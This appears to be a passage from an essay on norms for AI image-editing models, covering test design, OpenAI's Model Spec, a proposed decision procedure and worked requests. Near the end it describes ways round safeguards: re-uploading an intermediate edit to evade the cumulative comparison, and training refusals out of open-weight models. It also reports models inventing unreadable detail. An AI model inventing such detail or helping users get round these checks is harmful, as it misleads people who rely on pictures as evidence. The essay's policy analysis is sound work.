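Developers can also train models to leave more of a picture unchanged. In *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) had an AI model list the requested changes that were missing from each trial edit and the changes that nobody had requested. Training to reduce both kinds of error cut pixel changes outside the target by 8.4%. The gain was modest, but the list of unrequested changes is close to what a news editor would want to see.

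### What a test based on the professional codes would need

The professional codes often treat the same edit differently depending on the picture or its use. A test could send a system matched pairs of requests and check whether its responses differ in the right way.

| Request | Case where it is harmless or possible | Case where it should fail or prompt a question |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the grey mark | A speck on a family photograph | A faint band on a blot meant for publication |
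| Crop to the woman and the officer | The crop loses empty pavement | The crop loses a second officer with a raised baton |
| Add tears | An actor's own portrait for a film poster | A news photograph of a named woman's arrest |
| Deepen the dent | A car in an illustration | A photograph for an insurance claim |
| Make the number plate readable | The plate is dim but sharp | The plate is too small to read |

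EditSafetyBench also pairs pictures under the same instruction, but its unsafe pictures have alarming subjects, unlike a blot or a car door. Some pairs of ordinary pictures like these differ only in how someone will use the result, so the test would have to state the use in some versions and leave it out in others. This would show whether a system asks about the use when it matters.

The test would then have to compare the output with the original. *The Birthmark Standard* (2026), a proposal for authenticating photographs, suggests one way to make the comparison. Editing software declares what it did, such as raising the exposure by a certain amount. An auditor repeats that adjustment on random patches of the original and measures how far the result differs from the edited picture. If the software declared only a change in brightness but also added a pedestrian, the picture would fail as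 long as one of the patches included the pedestrian. The proposal also separates adjustments to tone and framing from changes to content, as news agencies do, although it counts every crop as an adjustment to framing.

Removals need particular care. In *Beyond Real or Fake*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish AI retouching that keeps the scene intact from tampering with its content. Their software locates changes by searching for parts of the edited picture that have no match in the original. They warn that it can miss a removal, because everything left may still have a match. Also searching for parts of the original that are missing from the edited picture should catch more removals, such as the poles, wires and legs that Allan Detrich erased.

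Finally, the test would need to recognise answers other than yes and no. The right response to the unreadable plate is to say that the picture doesn't contain the missing characters. *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) tested other impossible edits, such as changing the third pond in a picture with only one, and found that models rarely declined unless the prompt reminded them that they could. EditSafetyBench has no category for "I can't tell", and a test that counted this answer as over-refusal would reward a system that invented a sharp 8 instead.

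## How could these norms be written as instructions for an editing model?

An editing model is more likely to decline an impossible edit if its prompt says that it can. A developer who wants the model to answer "the picture doesn't show that" therefore has to include that answer in the model's instructions. Companies collect such instructions in behaviour specifications. OpenAI's, the Model Spec, covers the GPT models in ChatGPT and in other developers' products.

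### What OpenAI's Model Spec asks for

OpenAI published a reorganised edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI wants models to use good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. The new edition is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

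Two of the values described in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) bear closely on image editing. Honesty includes being truthful about what the model does and what it is uncertain about, so an editing model that guessed the last characters of a number plate should tell the user. Care includes following "relevant social and professional norms", which could include AP's rules when a news photographer asks for an edit. It is less clear what care requires when a car park owner asks, since he belongs to no profession with rules on pictures.

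Under the new edition, a model should also state its assumption or ask if a request is unclear or sensitive, or if the action would be costly, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). For example, if a payee's bank details have changed, an agent that pays bills automatically should ask before paying. An editing model should be similarly cautious about a grey mark beside a protein band, because a wrong guess about it could spoil the experiment's result.

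An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), from October 2025, had more specific rules that bear on pictures. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, with the most serious prohibitions unchanged. The October 2025 rules are therefore probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's approach, though some may have changed.

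One of them lets a model transform sensitive material that the user has supplied, for example by translating it, even if the model would not produce such material itself. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the material, so transforming it adds little risk. But the model should not "create or infer missing parts". OpenAI's examples concern text. Applied to pictures, the rule would let an editing model brighten a photograph of a shooting, but not draw a wound that a parked car had hidden. EditSafetyBench would score the brightening as a failure.

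Another rule is that the model should assume good intentions and comply when a user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the request. It should never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. OpenAI leaves scams and similar misuse mainly to other safeguards, such as monitoring accounts, because such misuse depends on what someone later does with the content. Under that approach, OpenAI would rely mainly on those safeguards, rather than the model, to catch a customer who adds a false dent to a photo of a car.

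The Model Spec also ranks instructions by authority. Root rules rank highest, and nobody outside OpenAI can override them. OpenAI's other rules come next, then the instructions of developers who build products on the model, then those of users. A newspaper could therefore build an editing tool on GPT, put AP's ban on removing objects in the developer instructions, and prevent its photographers from switching the ban off.

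OpenAI prefers this ranking to training a model that obeys only the instructions it considers good for society. That training would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", according to its *Our approach to the Model Spec*.

Writing a rule down does not ensure that a model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own specifications, using the developers' models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully reflect the new edition. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which teach a model little about difficult cases.

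### Proposals for the whole industry

The best-known proposal not produced by a single company is *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation of technology companies, media organisations and campaign groups. It is based on consent, disclosure and transparency, and it divides responsibility among the people who build the tools, make content with them and distribute that content. Its first backers included Adobe, the BBC, OpenAI and TikTok, according to Partnership on AI's *Industry leaders launch framework for responsible use of AI generated media*.

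The Partnership on AI's framework (2023) counts open-source developers and app stores among the builders. It asks builders to be open about their tools' limits and risks, and to give users a means of disclosure. Fenwick's *Partnership on AI Publishes Framework for Responsible Generative AI Practices* names C2PA's records as one such means. WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, supported spreading the duties in this way. Its *Building human rights oriented guidelines for synthetic media* (2023) argued that the people who make the content can't be the only ones accountable for harm.

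These duties fall on organisations. An app maker could meet all of them by publishing its tool's limits and attaching a record to every file, and its editing model could still draw a clear 8 on an unreadable number plate. Preventing that requires instructions the model follows on each request.

### A decision procedure

The procedure below is based on the professional codes, but it isn't a published standard or any company's policy. An editing model would work through five questions about each request.

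1. **Does the edit sexualise, degrade or endanger a depicted person?** If so, and the person has not agreed, the model refuses. A label would not help, because the wrong does not depend on anyone being fooled. This comes from the NPPA's duty of respect and the medical journals' rules on consent.
2. **What might the picture be used to prove?** The model looks for signs that someone could rely on the picture, such as an injury, damage, a document, a measurement or a news event. If it finds none, it complies.
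3. **Does the edit add, remove or change information on that point?** Brightening a whole blot evenly does not, but erasing a mark beside a band does. This is the journals' rule on specific features, limited to the features that matter.
4. **Is the result likely to be passed off as a record?** A cartoon of an arrest is not, but a realistic photograph of one is. AP applies a similar test when it requires its designers' composites to be obvious graphics.
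5. **Can the original or a note of the change travel with the picture?** Forensic examiners can make strong changes because the court gets the original and the log. If the picture will probably travel alone, any warning has to be visible in the picture itself.

The answers lead to one of five responses, and the model should choose the least restrictive one that prevents the harm.

| Response | When it fits |
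|---|---|
| Comply | The edit changes nothing that anyone is likely to rely on, or viewers can see the change for themselves |
| Comply and say what was invented | The user is the person who might be misled, or can pass the warning on |
| Comply with a visible mark | Strangers could take the result for a record, but honest users can live with a mark |
| Offer a non-generative alternative | A fixed filter can do the legitimate part of the job |
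| Refuse | The edit wrongs someone, or a mark would not prevent the harm |

A specification might turn the three questions about evidence into an instruction like this:

> If people could rely on the picture as evidence of an event, an injury, damage, a document or a measurement, do not redraw anything relevant to that evidence. Use a fixed filter if that meets the user's need. If the picture does not contain the detail the user wants, tell them. Make a realistic change to such a picture only if viewers will be able to see that it was edited.

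A rule's place in the ranking matters as much as its wording. The ban on sexualising real people without their consent belongs at the root level, since no customer has a good reason to lift it. The instruction about evidence would work better as a default that developers, but not users, can change. A film studio could then switch it off for its own staff and a newspaper could tighten it, but a driver planning a false insurance claim could not remove it by asking.

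### Eight requests

| Request | What the picture might prove | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a blemish from a wedding portrait | Very little | Comply |
| Sharpen a number plate | Which car was there | Offer a non-generative alternative |
| Add a dent to a rental car | Who owes money for damage | Comply with a visible mark |
| Blur a protester's face | Who was at the protest | Comply |
| Clean up a gel band | How much protein a sample contained | Offer a non-generative alternative |
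| Make a politician smirk at a funeral | How she behaved | Refuse, and offer a cartoon |
| Fill a crack through a great-grandmother's mouth | What she looked like | Comply and say what was invented |
| Take the mask off a masked officer | Who he is | Refuse |

World Press Photo would exclude the edited wedding portrait, because its rules forbid removing physical marks from a face or body, even in posed portraits. But the couple haven't entered a contest, and nobody will use the picture for research, so the model can retouch the groom's skin. A bruise on the bride's arm would be a harder case, since it might one day be evidence of violence. She may still want it gone from the picture on her wall, so the model should remove it and suggest that she keep the original.

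The number plate needs a different tool. Under OpenAI's 2025 definitions, image generation and code execution are both tools that the model can call. A chat model could therefore use code to brighten the plate and enlarge it by copying pixels, without sending it to the image generator. The model should then tell the user which characters remain unreadable. If he asks it to guess, it can suggest candidates in text, where they look like guesses.

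Writing "simulated" across the door of the rental car would leave the picture usable in a guide to reporting damage but useless for a claim. If the user mentions a claim, the model should refuse outright.

AP rarely allows blurred faces, but a visible blur misleads nobody and may protect a protester from reprisals. The model should use a fixed filter instead of generating a new face. A solid block would be safer than a light blur, which an examiner can sometimes partly reverse. If the picture might also show a crime, the user should keep the original file.

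For the gel band, the model can't tell whether a faint smudge is a stain or protein, so it should leave the smudge alone, offer to adjust the whole image evenly, and remind the author that the journal may ask for the source data. If a teacher wants a tidy diagram of a typical result, the model can draw one from scratch and label it.

Adding a smirk to the politician's face at the funeral is a realistic change to a news event, and it alters what viewers would judge her on. A request from her own office to make her look sadder there should get the same answer, because it would falsify the record just as much. A warmer smile in her official portrait matters less, since nobody looks at a posed portrait to learn how she behaved, so the model can make that edit if her office asks.

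The family can write on the back of the great-grandmother's new print that a computer generated her mouth. The note is a crude provenance record, but it should last as long as the print.

After Renee Good's killing, the face generated for the masked officer helped direct anger at two men called Steve Grove, neither of whom was in the original picture. The procedure's question about danger should therefore also cover anyone viewers might mistake for the depicted person. An accurate unmasking could endanger the officer too, but the model can't provide one.

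### Unseen uses and unverifiable purposes

An editing model has no information about where a picture will go after it leaves the app. Forensic laboratories have this problem too, and SWGDE warns that the end use of any image may change over time. But the model often doesn't need this information. For example, a close-up of a car door beside a rental company's sticker looks like evidence wherever the user sends it.

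This reply fails for pictures that become important only later. A tourist may erase a parked car from a street scene on Monday, and the police may want to know on Friday who was parked there. Only a ban on all removals would prevent this, but an editing model for ordinary customers would then have to refuse much of its everyday work. Saving the original automatically would limit the loss, but it would also leave users with unedited copies of pictures they had cropped or blurred for privacy.

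Purposes are no easier to check, since a dishonest customer can say that the dent is for a film. OpenAI has faced the same problem with written answers, because someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework may be preparing a display or building a bomb. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes training that puts more weight on what the model's answer contains than on a guess about the user's intent. The visible mark applies this idea to pictures, because a marked picture of the dent is useful to most honest users but few dishonest ones.

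A model can still take a person's stated purpose into account, but only to make its response stricter. It can also ask how the image will be used so that it can choose an editing method. For example, asking "Is this for a research figure?" helps an honest scientist who doesn't know the journal's rules, and it is consistent with OpenAI's 2025 ban on questioning people to decide whether to refuse them.

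This arrangement puts some honest people at a disadvantage. A studio can get the mark removed through the developer's settings because its contract names someone who is accountable. A student making a film at home has no such contract, so they must accept the mark or use another editor. Consent rules can also block honest users. A woman who wants to see herself in a bikini may be refused because the model can't tell that she is the woman in the photograph. An identity check might fix that, but many people would reasonably dislike handing over a document to edit a holiday picture.

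A dishonest customer can also crop out the mark or paint over it. Neither the procedure nor any other instructions to a single model can stop that.

### Small edits that add up

Suppose a user asks an editing model to darken a suspect's face by 5%, ten times in a row. Each step looks like an ordinary adjustment, but the face ends up with 0.95^10, or about 60%, of its original brightness, and the result may resemble TIME's cover of O. J. Simpson. A user could also thin out a crowd one person at a time.

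The model should therefore compare each result with the first picture the user uploaded, not with the previous version. Forensic examiners similarly log every step from the original. Newer editors should accumulate fewer accidental changes. ChatGPT Images 2.5, for example, keeps faces and backgrounds stable across repeated edits, according to PhotoWorkout's *We Ran OpenAI's New Image Model on Real Photos*.

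The comparison fails if the user saves the fifth version and uploads it in a new conversation, because the model will treat it as the original. A surviving watermark or signed record might reveal the earlier edits, but no method yet fully prevents a patient user from evading the comparison this way.

### Artists and satirists

Artists have reason to object to rules taken from journalism, science and forensics, where images serve as records. A visible mark can ruin a picture, and a model that asked what each collage might prove would be tiresome. But the questions about evidence don't arise for most art, because a picture of, say, a city under the sea is unlikely to be passed off as a record.

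Disclosure can also be part of the work. The documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* replaced the faces of people fleeing anti-gay persecution with those of volunteers, and put a soft halo around the new faces so viewers could tell they were not the originals. Partnership on AI's *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* cites the halo as a disclosure method that adds to a work instead of detracting from it. An editing model could offer a similarly marked replacement face to a user who wants to protect a protester's identity but finds a solid block ugly.

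Satire is harder to accommodate. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, her defence of OpenAI's permissive image rules, Joanne Jang wrote that banning swastikas completely could erase meaningful conversations, since they also appear in educational and cultural work. A complete ban on degrading pictures could do the same. A satirist may want to show a minister grovelling before a donor in order to degrade him.

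A specification can reduce this problem by listing what counts as degrading, such as sexual poses, racial caricature and mockery of the dead, instead of leaving the model to judge taste. It can also allow much rougher treatment of public figures in drawings than in realistic pictures. These rules still exclude satire that works only if viewers believe the picture for a few seconds, because some people will see it and never see the punchline. The procedure gives priority to protecting these viewers, but someone who puts more weight on artistic freedom could reasonably choose otherwise.

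### Models that run without the rules

Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose trained numbers are public, and run it without the company's filters. Its maker can train the procedure into the model, but a skilled user can train it out. According to Content Authenticity Initiative's *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?*, the Partnership on AI also asks open-source developers to provide means of disclosure, but its framework is voluntary and doesn't replace regulation. Instructions for a model can't stop someone determined to make a fake nude or a false dent on their own computer, so protection has to come from the law and from checks by whoever receives the picture.

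The objection is weaker for harm that nobody intended. The car park's owner wanted to find a driver and MS NOW wanted a portrait of Alex Pretti, so neither had any reason to look for an editor without rules. If the owner's app had marked the fifth character as unreadable, he might have asked the neighbours about both possible cars, or not asked them at all.
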